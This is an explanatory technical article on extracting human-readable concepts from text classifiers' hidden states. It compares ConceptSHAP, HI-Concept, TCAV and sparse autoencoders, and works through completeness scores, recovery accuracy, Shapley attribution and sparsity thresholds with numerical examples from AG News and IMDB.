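# Extracting concepts from text classifiers: sparsity thresholds, diversity penalties and recovery accuracy

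## Concepts as directions in a text classifier's hidden states

A text classifier assigns each piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as the newspaper section a story belongs in or whether a film review is favourable. Many text classifiers are now language models, neural networks that engineers first train on large amounts of general text and then fine-tune on labelled examples. These models are accurate, but they compute the label from long rows of numbers that a person can't interpret by looking at them. Concept extraction methods rewrite those numbers as a small set of quantities that a person may be able to name, such as "tennis" or "oil prices". The rewriting is useful only if the classifier still gives the same answers when it works from the shorter version, so most of the methods also test for that.

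### From a headline to a label

In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) use a text-generating model as a classifier for AG News, a collection of news stories sorted into four topics. After each story they list the topics with their numbers (0 for World, 1 for Sports, 2 for Business, 3 for Sci/Tech), and they train the model to continue the text with the right number. In their example, a story headlined "Roddick and Williams to Star on Sunday at U.S. Open", the right number is 1.

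The model cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The model's layers then update these vectors in turn, adding information from other tokens to each one. Near the final layer, the vector at the last position summarizes the whole story, and the model computes its answer from it. In Pythia-1B, one of the seven models that Le Bail and colleagues tested, this vector has 2,048 entries.

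To obtain this vector, the extraction methods split the classifier f in two at a chosen layer. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method HI-Concept, writes the split as f = ψ∘φ. The lower part φ turns the text x into a hidden state h = φ(x), and the upper part ψ turns h into a probability for each label. The split leaves the model's computation unchanged, but it lets a researcher replace h with another vector and see what label ψ then produces.

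Which vector counts as h depends on the type of model. BERT and similar models place a special classification token (CLS) at the start of every text and compute the label from its vector, so that vector is the hidden state. Models that process text from left to right, such as Pythia and GPT-J, have processed the whole text only at the end, so Le Bail and colleagues use the vector of the token just before the label. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) introduced ConceptSHAP in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. Their text classifier was a four-layer convolutional network, which processes short stretches of text separately, and they took one vector for each window of ten consecutive words.

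If each vector represents a window of words, a concept applies to phrases and can be interpreted by listing the phrases closest to it. One of the four concepts that Yeh and colleagues found in film reviews was close to phrases full of words such as "worst", "awful" and "waste". If a single vector represents the whole text, the concept applies to the whole text, and a second technique has to trace it back to particular words. Zhao and colleagues do this by passing relevance scores and gradients back through BERT's layers. Le Bail and colleagues use integrated gradients, which score each word by how strongly the concept responds to it, but they warn that these scores are noisy and often spread thinly over the sentence.

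The user also has to choose a layer. Yeh and colleagues advise starting with the layer next to the output and moving down until the concepts suit the user. Zhao and colleagues recommend the penultimate layer, where BERT's concepts mostly matched one news topic each. In lower layers they found concepts that mixed topics, including one made up largely of adjectives. But they used the CLS vector only at the top and the vectors of individual tokens in earlier layers, so their comparison of layers also compares whole texts with single words.

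### Rewriting the hidden state

A concept vector c is a direction in the space of hidden states. To find out how strongly concept j is present in a text, ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept take the inner product of h with c_j, after scaling both to length one, and set the result to zero if it falls below a threshold β:

z_j = h · c_j if this is at least β, and 0 otherwise.

The number z_j is the concept's activation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Roddick story has inner products of 0.71 with a tennis direction, 0.12 with a war direction and 0.05 with an oil direction. With β = 0.3 its activations are 0.71, 0 and 0. A reconstruction network g then builds a full-sized vector ĥ = g(z) out of these few numbers, and ψ computes a label from ĥ as if it were the original hidden state. The whole path is

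x → h → z → ĥ → ψ(ĥ),

and the share of texts on which ψ(ĥ) and ψ(h) give the same label is the recovery accuracy. The classifier stays frozen throughout. Training adjusts only the concept vectors and g.

The user chooses the number of concepts, m. Yeh and colleagues extracted 4 from their film-review classifier, and Zhao and colleagues used 10 in their main experiments. Le Bail and colleagues used 20, so 20 numbers replace the 2,048 in Pythia-1B's hidden state.

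A sparse autoencoder computes features z from the hidden state h, using a learned matrix and an activation function that leaves few features above zero. It then computes ĥ, a reconstruction of h, from z with a second matrix, whose columns serve as the concept vectors. Le Bail and colleagues' ClassifSAE adds a classifier that learns to reproduce the language model's labels from a small subset of the features.

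The meaning of a concept vector depends on the form of g. In a sparse autoencoder, ĥ is a weighted sum of the concept vectors plus a constant, so switching off concept j subtracts exactly z_j times its vector. In ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept, g is a two-layer network. The concept vector determines how to detect the concept in h, but the effect of removing the concept from ĥ can depend on which other concepts are active. This follows from the formulas and is a reason for caution about calling a concept vector "the direction" the classifier uses.

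### Why words and neurons were not enough

The most common explanations of a single prediction are attributions, which score how much each input feature, such as a word or a pixel, contributed to the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, objected that a map of these scores covers only one input, so a person must examine many maps before drawing any conclusion about a class, and that the user cannot choose which concepts the map picks out. They also cited experiments in which networks with randomised weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks, which casts doubt on whether such maps show what a network learned. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argues that scores for individual pixels do not answer questions about a concept, such as "Did the 'human' concept matter?"

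These arguments came from work on images, but two basketball stories in AG News show how they apply to text. One reports that the American "dream team" led Spain 44–42 at halftime in Athens. The dataset labels it World, but the BERT model that Zhao and colleagues studied classified it as Sports. Their leading concept for the story picked out "dream team", "game" and the names of countries. The other story reports Lithuania's Olympic win over the United States. The dataset labels it Sports, but the Pythia-1B model of Le Bail and colleagues classified it as World. ClassifSAE found three active concepts: two associated with Sports, and one associated with World that responded strongly to the news-agency mark "(AFP) AFP". A word score alone could have flagged "AFP", but the concept also links the mark to World news, because most of the other stories on which it is active are World news.

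The researchers who invented the methods chose both examples as illustrations, and Le Bail and colleagues infer the cause of the error from the strength of the activation. In these examples, Olympic basketball appears under two different AG News topics, so some of a classifier's "errors" are arguable.

Early work tried to match concepts to individual neurons, where a neuron is one entry of the hidden state. Le Bail and colleagues recount that the results were mixed, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Directions that combine many neurons turned out to be easier to interpret. A single neuron is a direction that lies along one axis, and training doesn't force a network's concepts to line up with the axes.

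### Concepts that people supply and concepts that a method finds

Kim and colleagues showed how to find such a direction for a concept chosen in advance. In their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), an analyst studying "striped" collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In some of their experiments, 30 pictures were enough. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept vector c.

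The next step measures whether the concept matters for a class k, say zebras. For each zebra picture one computes the directional derivative

S = ∇ψ_k(h) · c,

the rate at which the score for "zebra" rises as the hidden state moves a little way along c. (For this step ψ_k is the raw score for class k before conversion to a probability.) The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive. It ignores the size of S. Kim and colleagues also noticed that any two sets of pictures will yield some vector, even if both are random, so they repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

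TCAV works on a finished network without retraining, but the analyst has to think of the concept first. Yeh and colleagues add that ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still leave most of the prediction unexplained, and that a derivative can miss concepts whose effect on the output is not roughly linear. In the notation above, TCAV has a c but no g. It never rebuilds the hidden state, so it cannot show how much of the classifier's behaviour the chosen concepts cover.

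Unsupervised discovery methods, including ConceptSHAP, HI-Concept and sparse autoencoders, search for concept vectors directly instead of starting from hand-picked examples. They are unsupervised only in the sense that nobody labels the concepts. Apart from the plain sparse autoencoder, these methods still train against the classifier's own predictions, which Yeh and colleagues call indirect supervision. After training, someone has to read the texts that activate each concept and decide what, if anything, they have in common.

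### Explaining a finished classifier or building a different one

All of the methods so far are post-hoc, meaning they work on an existing classifier without changing it. The alternative is to build the concepts into the model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, named this design. One part of the model predicts a set of concepts that people have specified, such as bone spurs in an X-ray, and a second part computes the answer, such as the severity of arthritis, from those predictions only. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) traces the idea to attribute-based image classifiers of 2009, which needed people to annotate every training example with its concepts, and notes that most work on such models still concerns images.

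A bottleneck model computes its prediction from the concept scores alone, so the scores certainly enter into it. A post-hoc method has to demonstrate that its concept scores do too. Kim and colleagues give a practical reason to use a post-hoc method anyway, which is that replacing a classifier that already works well may be costly.

The word "bottleneck" causes some confusion because the post-hoc literature also uses it. Zhao and colleagues call their extractor "bottleneck-shaped", meaning that h passes through the few numbers in z on its way to ĥ, and Kim and colleagues use the word for the layer whose activations they record. Neither usage makes the classifier a concept bottleneck model, because the original classifier still computes its labels from h, and only the researchers use z. Sparse autoencoders do not have a narrow middle layer. Le Bail and colleagues made theirs twice as wide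 as the hidden state and relied on most of its entries being zero.

### The four datasets

Most of the measurements on post-hoc methods for text come from four datasets. The current version of AG News comes from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015), by Xiang Zhang, Junbo Zhao and Yann LeCun. According to *A Multilingual Encoding Method for Text Classification and Dialect Identification* (2019), it contains the titles and short descriptions of articles from the four largest categories of a corpus of about 496,000 articles, with 30,000 training items and 1,900 test items per category. IMDB consists of film reviews. The other two datasets contain tweets and come from *TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020), a set of seven tasks assembled from earlier competitions. The sizes below are from Le Bail and colleagues, and the last column gives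 the range of accuracy across their seven classifiers.

| Dataset | Labels | Training texts | Test texts | Average words | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | World, Sports, Business, Sci/Tech | 120,000 | 7,600 | 38 | 89.2–94.6% |
| IMDB | positive, negative | 25,000 | 25,000 | 234 | 80.8–96.7% |
| TweetEval Offensive | offensive, non-offensive | 12,000 | 2,000 | 23 | 76.6–82.9% |
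| TweetEval Sentiment | positive, neutral, negative | 45,600 | 14,300 | 19 | 65.2–73.2% |

The classifiers range from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to Llama 3.1 Instruct, with 8 billion. On every dataset, either Llama or Mistral-7B Instruct has the lowest accuracy. Le Bail and colleagues did not change the weights of these two models and trained only an extra piece of input that steers them towards the task. An extraction method is meant to reproduce the classifier's answers, including its mistakes, so on TweetEval Sentiment a perfect set of concepts would reproduce a wrong answer for more than a quarter of the tweets.

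Studies of the same dataset do not always use the same texts. Yeh and colleagues divided IMDB into 37,500 training and 12,500 test reviews, while Zhao and colleagues list 37,500 and 2,500. For the tweets, Barbieri and colleagues give official test sets of 860 (Offensive) and 11,906 (Sentiment), both smaller than the figures in the table. Adding the validation tweets brings the totals to 2,184 and 13,906, so Le Bail and colleagues may have combined the validation and test sets, although they mention only a test split.

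### Five requirements

Researchers want the concepts this procedure produces to have five properties, and a method that does well on one often does worse on another. Completeness means that the activations retain enough of the hidden state for ψ to give the same labels as before. Sparsity means that each concept is active on only some texts and each text activates only a few concepts. Diversity means that the concept vectors point in different directions, so that the concepts do not repeat the same idea. Causal influence means that the classifier's probabilities change when a researcher sets a concept's activation to zero. Readability means that the texts on which a concept is active share something a person can recognise and name.

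## Completeness and the recovery of the classifier's predictions

Researchers can measure completeness more directly than the other four properties. They count how many labels ψ predicts correctly from ĥ instead of h. The correct label can mean either the one in the dataset or the one the classifier predicted from h. The literature also uses "reconstruction" for the distance between ĥ and h, which doesn't involve labels. A set of concepts can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

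### The completeness score

Yeh and colleagues start from an idea in statistics. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything the full data could reveal about some quantity. A set of concepts is complete, in their sense, if its activations are a sufficient statistic for the classifier's output, so that the rest of the hidden state would add nothing to a prediction of that output. Their completeness score measures how close a set of concepts comes to this:

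η = (A_concepts − a_r) / (A_f − a_r).

Here A_f is the original classifier's accuracy on a validation set, measured against the dataset's labels, and a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. A_concepts is the highest accuracy that any reconstruction network g could reach on the same texts when ψ computes the label from g(z). Subtracting a_r makes completeness 0 when A_concepts equals the accuracy of random guessing, and the division makes it 1 when A_concepts equals A_f.

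On the IMDB film reviews, the convolutional classifier had an accuracy of 0.9 and its four concepts had a completeness score of 0.97. Chance is 0.5 for two equally common labels, so the accuracy from the concepts alone was about

0.5 + 0.97 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.888.

On 12,500 test reviews, that is a loss of about 150 correct answers.

This is a weaker compression than "four concepts" makes it sound, because each window of ten words has its own four activations. A review of 234 words, the IMDB average, has 225 such windows and up to 900 activations, and g receives all of them in order.

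Nobody can try every possible g, so Yeh and colleagues train one network with two layers and 500 hidden units and use its accuracy. A better g may exist, so the measured score can underestimate the best-case score. Adding a concept can never lower the best-case score, because g can ignore it. Methods can therefore be compared fairly only at the same number of concepts.

The score also works for concepts that people supply. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends computing it after an analyst has labelled some concepts for TCAV, and labelling more if the score is too low. Yeh and colleagues suggest that if the score is high but the concepts make no sense to a reader, the network may be basing its decisions on something that is hard to explain.

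### Training the concept vectors and g together

Accuracy is a poor target for training. A small change to a concept vector usually changes no labels, so the accuracy stays constant and gradient descent has no direction to follow. Yeh and colleagues therefore maximise a surrogate, the log-probability of the right label:

maximise log ψ_y(g(z)) over c_1…c_m and g,

where ψ_y is the probability of the dataset's label y. Suppose ψ gives a favourable review a probability of 0.6 for "positive" when it works from ĥ. The label is already right, but the log-probability is −0.51, and raising the probability to 0.9 would bring it to −0.11. Training can go on improving ĥ after the accuracy has stopped moving.

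The full objective adds two terms, one that keeps each concept vector near its closest training examples and one that keeps the vectors apart. Yeh and colleagues advise making these terms as strong as possible while keeping completeness high, usually above 0.95. When they trained on these two terms alone, without the log-probability, completeness was much lower on both of their image datasets.

The definition requires the best g for a given set of concepts, and the best g changes whenever the concepts change. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference asked Yeh and colleagues whether one would have to search for a new g after every update. In the version published there, they answer that gradient descent updates g and the concepts together, and that when it converges, g is at least a local optimum for the final concepts. They report that the whole procedure took less than 20 minutes on IMDB with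 one graphics card.

They motivate the loss by comparing it to a topic model, a statistical model in which each text has hidden topics that determine its label. The likelihood in such a model is an average over all the ways of assigning topics to a text, but the loss uses the average assignment. The reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper called this approximation "extremely poor" unless the assignments vary little. This weakens the analogy more than the method, because the loss is also the ordinary one for training a classifier and doesn't need a topic model.

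### True labels, the classifier's labels and squared error

Le Bail and colleagues measure completeness by recovery accuracy (RAcc), which compares the label from ĥ with the label from h and does not use the dataset's labels. Suppose the classifier h mistakes a sarcastic review for a favourable one, and ĥ, the version rebuilt from concepts, labels it correctly. This correction raises the completeness score η but lowers recovery accuracy, because the two labels differ. A network g trained on the dataset's labels can learn such corrections, so η could in principle exceed 1.

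On IMDB, the classifier is wrong on 10% of reviews and the concept version on about 11.2%. The two disagree on 1.2% of reviews if the concept version repeats all of the classifier's errors and adds a few, and on 21.2% if they never make a mistake on the same review. The completeness score of 0.97 is therefore compatible with any recovery accuracy between 78.8% and 98.8%, and Yeh and colleagues do not report the actual figure.

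When explaining a classifier, its own predictions are a better reference than the true labels. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that decides on loans. Whether the borrowers repaid has no bearing on how much their profession influenced the model. The paper's analysis of the completeness score therefore replaces the true label y with the model's prediction. A_f is then 1, because the original classifier always agrees with itself, and η becomes the best possible recovery accuracy, rescaled so that chance is 0.

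With this change, Feng and colleagues can compute the best accuracy without training any g, at least for a single yes-or-no concept c and two labels that they write as +1 and −1:

A_concepts = ½ + ½ Σ |E[f(x) | c = ℓ]| · Pr(c = ℓ),

where the sum runs over the concept's two values ℓ. The formula describes a simple strategy, which is to look at the concept and guess the label that the classifier most often gives in that case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a concept for harsh words is present in 20% of reviews and that the classifier calls 90% of these negative. It calls 60% of the other reviews positive. The average label is −0.8 where the concept is present and 0.2 where it is absent, so the formula gives ½ + ½ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.66. Counting directly gives the same answer, since 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.66.

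Le Bail and colleagues define recovery accuracy without a correction for chance. A constant ĥ, which contains no information about the text, would reach 25% on AG News if the classifier predicted the four topics equally often. If a classifier labelled 70% of tweets inoffensive, a constant ĥ could reach 70%. Without this baseline, readers can't infer much about the concepts from recovery accuracy.

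Squared error leaves ψ out altogether. Sparse autoencoders often train on the normalised form

‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean hidden state of the training batch. The value is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a reconstruction no better than the mean. Le Bail and colleagues note that work on text-generating models often measures completeness this way. They prefer recovery accuracy for classifiers because later layers can discard directions of h that do not help with the label. Their own introduction is less clear on this, since it describes complete concepts as ones from which the layer's activations "can be reliably reconstructed", and recovery accuracy doesn't test that.

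### Perfect recovery with most of the hidden state gone

Suppose a classifier has two labels and a hidden state of 100 numbers, which vary independently around zero with the same spread. ψ outputs "positive" whenever the first number is above zero. A reconstruction that keeps the first number and sets the other 99 to zero has a recovery accuracy of 100%, although its normalised squared error is 0.99. If it instead keeps those 99 numbers and sets the first to zero, the error is only 0.01, but ψ gives every text the same label and recovery accuracy drops to about 50%.

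Real classifiers are less extreme, but Yeh and colleagues make the same point in their appendix about principal component analysis (PCA), which chooses the directions that minimise squared error. They prove that PCA also maximises a squared-error version of the completeness score if, among other conditions, ψ preserves distances and the classifier makes no mistakes. They call these assumptions "extremely stringent". Deep networks can turn a small difference in a hidden state into a large difference in the output, so a small reconstruction error does not guarantee that the labels stay the same.

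Losing 99 of the 100 numbers does no harm if ψ never uses them and the aim is to account for the label. This is common near the output. If ψ is a single linear layer, the choice among k labels depends on at most k − 1 directions of h, one for IMDB and three for AG News, so high recovery accuracy is easy to reach there. One concept that amounts to "this review is positive" would recover every label on IMDB, but a reader would learn nothing from it about why the classifier gave those labels.

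The loss matters in other circumstances. Recovery accuracy stays at 100% if the probability of "positive" falls from 0.99 to 0.51, so the classifier's confidence can change a lot without affecting it. It is also an average over one set of texts. If ψ uses some direction only for sarcasm, and one review in 200 is sarcastic, dropping that direction lowers recovery accuracy by at most half a percentage point. On a collection of sarcastic reviews, the same concepts could give a much lower recovery accuracy.

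Concepts may also predict the labels without being what the classifier uses. Suppose every unfavourable review in a test set contains a low rating such as "2/10". A concept for low ratings would recover every label, even if the classifier worked only from adjectives, because g could map "low rating" to whatever hidden state ψ treats as negative. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the completeness score measures whether a concept is sufficient to predict the label. TCAV, under restrictive assumptions, measures something closer to necessity, which is how strongly the concept is present when the model gives that label. In their example, knowing that a pictured animal is a Persian cat is sufficient for predicting "cat family" but not necessary, since a cheetah belongs to the family too.

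### The objection that g does the work

Together, g and ψ form a network that turns concept activations into labels, and g is trained to make those labels correct. A powerful g might use patterns in z that no reader of the concepts would notice, which would raise the concepts' completeness score. The NeurIPS reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper listed the architecture of g first among the choices whose effect the paper had not carefully discussed. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) points out, for image models, that any check of whether concepts represent the model's internal computation needs a surrogate, a function that combines the concepts into an output. In ConceptSHAP the surrogate is g followed by ψ.

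Suppose the lower layers of a review classifier already represent "not bad" as praise, so that ψ only has to read one direction running from unfavourable to favourable. An extraction method finds two concepts, "negation" and "harsh word". A harsh word makes a review unfavourable on its own but favourable when combined with a negation. A two-layer g can learn this rule and write the result into the direction that ψ reads. Completeness is then high, but g supplies the rule that connects the two concepts to the label, and nobody has checked that the classifier follows the same rule.

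Yeh and colleagues reply that ĥ still has to pass through the classifier's own upper layers. They kept ψ instead of training a completely new network to predict labels from z so that the score would take the classifier's architecture and parameters into account, and because training g alone takes much less computation.

The second reason is sound, but the definition of η weakens the first. If ψ labels one hidden state positive and another negative, a network g that always outputs one of these two can turn z into any pattern of labels. The best-case accuracy therefore depends only on how much information z contains about the label, and any other ψ that can produce both labels would give the same A_concepts. The formula of Feng and colleagues supports this, since ψ doesn't appear in it. In practice g has 500 hidden units and a limited training time, so ψ may make some difference, but the log-probability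 term doesn't reward ĥ for being close to h. The reply also assumes that ψ stays fixed, as Yeh and colleagues state in their main text. If ψ were trained along with g, the score would measure how well a new classifier can use the concepts.

Still, g cannot restore information that the activations have lost. The choice of concept vectors also matters, since concepts trained without the log-probability term have much lower completeness. Yeh and colleagues also built artificial images with up to 15 shapes in each, and made the labels depend on only five of the shapes, sometimes through rules that no single shape could satisfy. Their concept vectors distinguished images with and without each of the five shapes with an average accuracy of 0.98, compared with 0.876 for PCA. So training through a flexible g can find the right concepts, at least when those concepts are known and the images are simple.

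They report no comparison of this kind for text. A useful one would be to train g on four random directions and see how much of the 0.97 remains. With up to 900 activations for an average review, random directions might do fairly well. Another safeguard is a linear g, which Yeh and colleagues allow and sparse autoencoders use, because any rule that combines two concepts then has to come from ψ.

### Dividing the score among the concepts

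The completeness score belongs to a whole set of concepts. To find out how much each one contributes, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. They call the resulting score ConceptSHAP, and later papers use that name for the whole method. For concept i in a set of m concepts, it is

s_i = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S) ],

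where the sum runs over every subset S that doesn't contain i. The formula is easier to understand as a procedure. Add the concepts one at a time in a random order, and note how much η rises when concept i joins. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders.

The paper's example is the logical operation XOR, which for two concepts gives "yes" when exactly one of them is present. Suppose each is present in half of the texts, independently of the other. Knowing only one concept is then no better than guessing, so η is 0 for either concept alone. Both together determine the answer, so η is 1 for the pair. In either order, the first concept adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Scoring each concept alone would give both 0, while scoring each by how much η drops when it is removed from the pair would give both 1, for a total of 2. The same argument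 works for any number of concepts, since XOR of m concepts is unpredictable until the last one is known, so each has a Shapley value of 1/m.

Another reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper called this example "pathological", because a subset of real concepts usually gives partial information. The reviewer also worried that training might not easily find concepts that are useful only in combination. The artificial images partly address this worry, since several of their labels were XOR combinations of shapes.

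Yeh and colleagues chose the Shapley value because it is the only way of assigning credit that satisfies four conditions at once:

- Efficiency: the scores of all concepts add up to η for the full set.
- Symmetry: two concepts that contribute equally to every subset receive equal scores.
- Dummy: a concept that never changes η receives 0.
- Additivity: if someone combines two completeness scores as a weighted sum, each concept's credit is the same weighted sum of its credits.

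If a method finds the same important concept twice, the symmetry condition gives each copy half the credit, and both may look unimportant. The number of subsets needed to compute Shapley values exactly doubles with each added concept, from 16 for four concepts to more than a million for 20. Yeh and colleagues use KernelSHAP, which estimates the values by regression.

### Four concepts from film reviews

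Yeh and colleagues applied all of this to the IMDB classifier. For each concept, they collected the 500 ten-word phrases whose vectors lay closest to it and counted the words in them. To test whether such phrases affect the classifier, they added five of the 500, chosen at random, to the end of every test review and recorded the classifier's average score, where higher means more positive. The average was 0.516 without the added phrases.

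| Concept | Some frequent words (count) | ConceptSHAP score | Average after adding phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst (168), ever (69), awful (42), waste (34) | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not (58), too (23), even (19), never (14) | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | movies (19), like (18), love (15), good (12) | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent (50), perfectly (19), wonderful (19), hilarious (15) | 0.141 | 0.678 |

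The reviewer who criticised the XOR example had also asked for a control, because adding any text might disturb the classifier. In the published version, Yeh and colleagues report that five random sentences moved the average only to 0.498. The phrases themselves therefore have an effect, in the direction their words suggest. But almost any sentiment classifier would respond to "worst", "awful" and "waste", whichever method picked the phrases. The test changes the words of the review and leaves the concept vectors untouched, so it can't separate the influence of a concept from that of the words that come with it.

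Concept 2 has the highest ConceptSHAP score, although its phrases move the average much less than those of concept 1. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it detects mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. Their two measures also rank the positive concepts differently, with concept 3 having a higher ConceptSHAP score than concept 4 but a smaller effect when added. The rankings can differ because a ConceptSHAP score reflects how many labels a concept helps to get right, while the appending test measures how far some extreme examples move the output.

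The four ConceptSHAP scores add up to 0.901. By the efficiency condition they should add up to the completeness score of 0.97, and the paper does not explain the difference. KernelSHAP produces estimates, but with four concepts there are only 16 subsets to evaluate, so sampling error is not an obvious cause. In the code that Google Research published for the image experiment, the function that computes the Shapley values receives two hard-coded constants, 0.94 and 0.019. The second is close to chance accuracy for 50 kinds of animal, so the constants may be the accuracies used for rescaling. The text experiment may have used similar constants that did not match the accuracies behind the 0.97, which would make the total wrong, but this is a guess.

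The ranking of the concepts doesn't change if every score is too low by the same factor, but it could change if most of the missing 0.069 belongs to one concept, because concepts 1 and 2 differ by only 0.026 and concepts 3 and 4 by 0.033. The two negative concepts together account for 0.586 and the two positive ones for 0.315, so the missing 0.069 could not reverse the order of these totals.

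## Sparsity thresholds and other limits on when a concept is active

Sparsity keeps explanations short. If a news story activates two of a classifier's 20 concepts, a person can check both against the story. If the story activates all 20 to different degrees, the explanation is a row of 20 numbers, which may be little easier to interpret than the hidden state. But setting an activation to zero also removes information from the input to g, so sparsity can lower recovery accuracy.

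### Concepts per text and texts per concept

A method can limit how many concepts are active on one text, or how many texts activate one concept. In a table of activations with one row per text and one column per concept, the first limit keeps the number of nonzero entries in each row small, and the second does the same for each column.

The average number of concepts active per text equals the number of concepts times the average share of texts on which each is active. If each of 20 concepts is active on 10% of texts, for example, the average text activates two concepts. These averages can hide very uneven patterns of activation, though. With 1,000 texts and 20 concepts, the same two concepts could be active on every text and the other 18 on none. Every explanation would be short, but all would contain the same two concepts. Alternatively, all 20 concepts could be active on the same 100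 texts and on no others. Each concept would be active on only 10% of texts, but 100 texts would have explanations with 20 concepts and 900 would have none.

Limiting the number of concepts per text reduces how much a person has to read. Each concept also needs to be active on few enough texts that they can have something specific in common. For example, a concept that is active on 90% of news stories is very unlikely to mean "tennis".

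Some methods have neither kind of sparsity. Le Bail and colleagues' comparison includes one such method, independent component analysis (ICA), an older technique that separates a signal into statistically independent parts. ICA's activations are never exactly zero, so every concept is active on every text.

### The threshold function, step by step

ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept make activations sparse with the threshold β, and their papers write the operation as TH(h · c, β). In ConceptSHAP, Yeh and colleagues also rescale the result, so the full calculation has four steps:

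1. Scale h and every c to length one.
2. Take the inner product of h with each c.
3. Set every product below β to zero.
4. Divide the remaining numbers by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that the list of activations z also has length one.

Suppose a classifier of news stories has four concepts, and a story about Olympic basketball has products of 0.42 for sport, 0.27 for foreign affairs, 0.15 for money and 0.04 for computing. The activations depend on β as follows.

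| β | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0.42, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 0.2 | (0.42, 0.27, 0, 0) | (0.84, 0.54, 0, 0) |
| 0.1 | (0.42, 0.27, 0.15, 0) | (0.81, 0.52, 0.29, 0) |
| 0 | (0.42, 0.27, 0.15, 0.04) | (0.80, 0.52, 0.29, 0.08) |

A report on a league match has the same product for sport as the Olympic story, 0.42, but only 0.05 for foreign affairs and at most 0.05 for the other two concepts. At β = 0.3 both stories become (1, 0, 0, 0). The reconstruction network g then produces the same ĥ for both, and ψ gives both the same label. If the original classifier labels the Olympic story World and the match report Sports, the concepts can't recover both labels. At β = 0.2 the stories' concept vectors still differ, so g can learn to separate them.

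Since β is never below zero, step 3 also removes every negative product. A review whose hidden state points strongly away from a "praise" vector, with a product of −0.8, gets the same 0 as a review that has nothing to do with praise. ConceptSHAP therefore needs a separate vector for criticism to measure how strong the criticism is. Of the four film-review concepts, two were indeed unfavourable and two favourable.

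### What rescaling removes

Step 4 keeps the proportions between the surviving activations but discards their overall strength. A concept that survives alone therefore always has an activation of 1, whether its product was 0.31 or 0.95. A product of 0.29 gives 0, so a tiny change in the hidden state can switch the activation between 0 and 1.

In the film-review classifier, each window of ten words has its own activations, and Yeh and colleagues rescale each window separately. If only the concept for harsh words remains active in a window, a mildly harsh window counts as much as a very harsh one. As a result, g can use the number and positions of harsh windows in a review, but not how harsh each one is.

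If no concept survives in a hidden state, step 4 would divide zero by zero, so a program has to handle this case separately, for instance by leaving all the activations at zero. When one vector represents the whole text, g then receives the same zeros for every such text and assigns them all the same label.

If β is so high that no text activates more than one concept, z can take only m + 1 values, one for each concept and one for "none". With four concepts, ψ then receives at most five different hidden states. When the concept vectors are at right angles to one another, this happens for any β above about 0.71, because the squares of the products can't add up to more than 1. For the same reason, at most 1/β² concepts can be active on a text at lower thresholds, which is 11 concepts at β = 0.3, 25 at 0.2 and 100 at 0.1. With 20 such concepts, a threshold of 0.3 guarantees that at least nine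 are inactive on every text, while 0.2 and 0.1 don't guarantee that any are inactive. More concepts can be active at once if their vectors overlap.

Thresholding and rescaling also limit how the concept vectors are trained, which Yeh and colleagues do not discuss. A small change to a concept vector leaves the activation at 0 when the product is below β, and at 1 when the concept is the only one that survives. In both cases the log-probability term has no gradient with respect to the concept vectors. Hidden states with one active concept or none can therefore train g, but they do not move the concept vectors through this term. The coherence and diversity terms are unaffected because they act on the vectors directly. A high threshold combined with rescaling thus weakens the part of the training that connects the concepts to the classifier.

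### Which methods rescale

Yeh and colleagues say step 4 is for numerical stability. For HI-Concept, Zhao and colleagues describe the first three steps and then pass the result to g. They call the activations "normalized" in one place, but this could refer to the scaling in step 1. *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the published version, defines the activations by the same threshold function, also without a fourth step. Le Bail and colleagues, who ran both methods, write the activation as TH(h · c, β) and mention neither scaling.

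They presumably scaled the vectors to length one, because thresholds such as 0.3 mean little otherwise. If h had length 20, a product of 0.3 would correspond to only 0.015 between vectors of length one, which almost any loosely related text could reach. It is harder to tell whether they also applied step 4. Anyone repeating the comparison would need to know, because at the same β, ConceptSHAP gives g less information with rescaling than without it.

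### Rules for choosing β

Yeh and colleagues used β = 0.2 for their artificial images of shapes, 0.3 for film reviews and 0 for photographs of animals. At β = 0 any positive product counts as an activation, so the threshold did little to make the animal concepts sparse. When they varied β from 0 to 0.3 on the artificial images, completeness and the score for how well the concepts matched the true shapes both stayed above 0.93, and they concluded that the method isn't sensitive to β on that dataset. They report no such test for text, where concepts are less clear-cut than shapes on a blank background.

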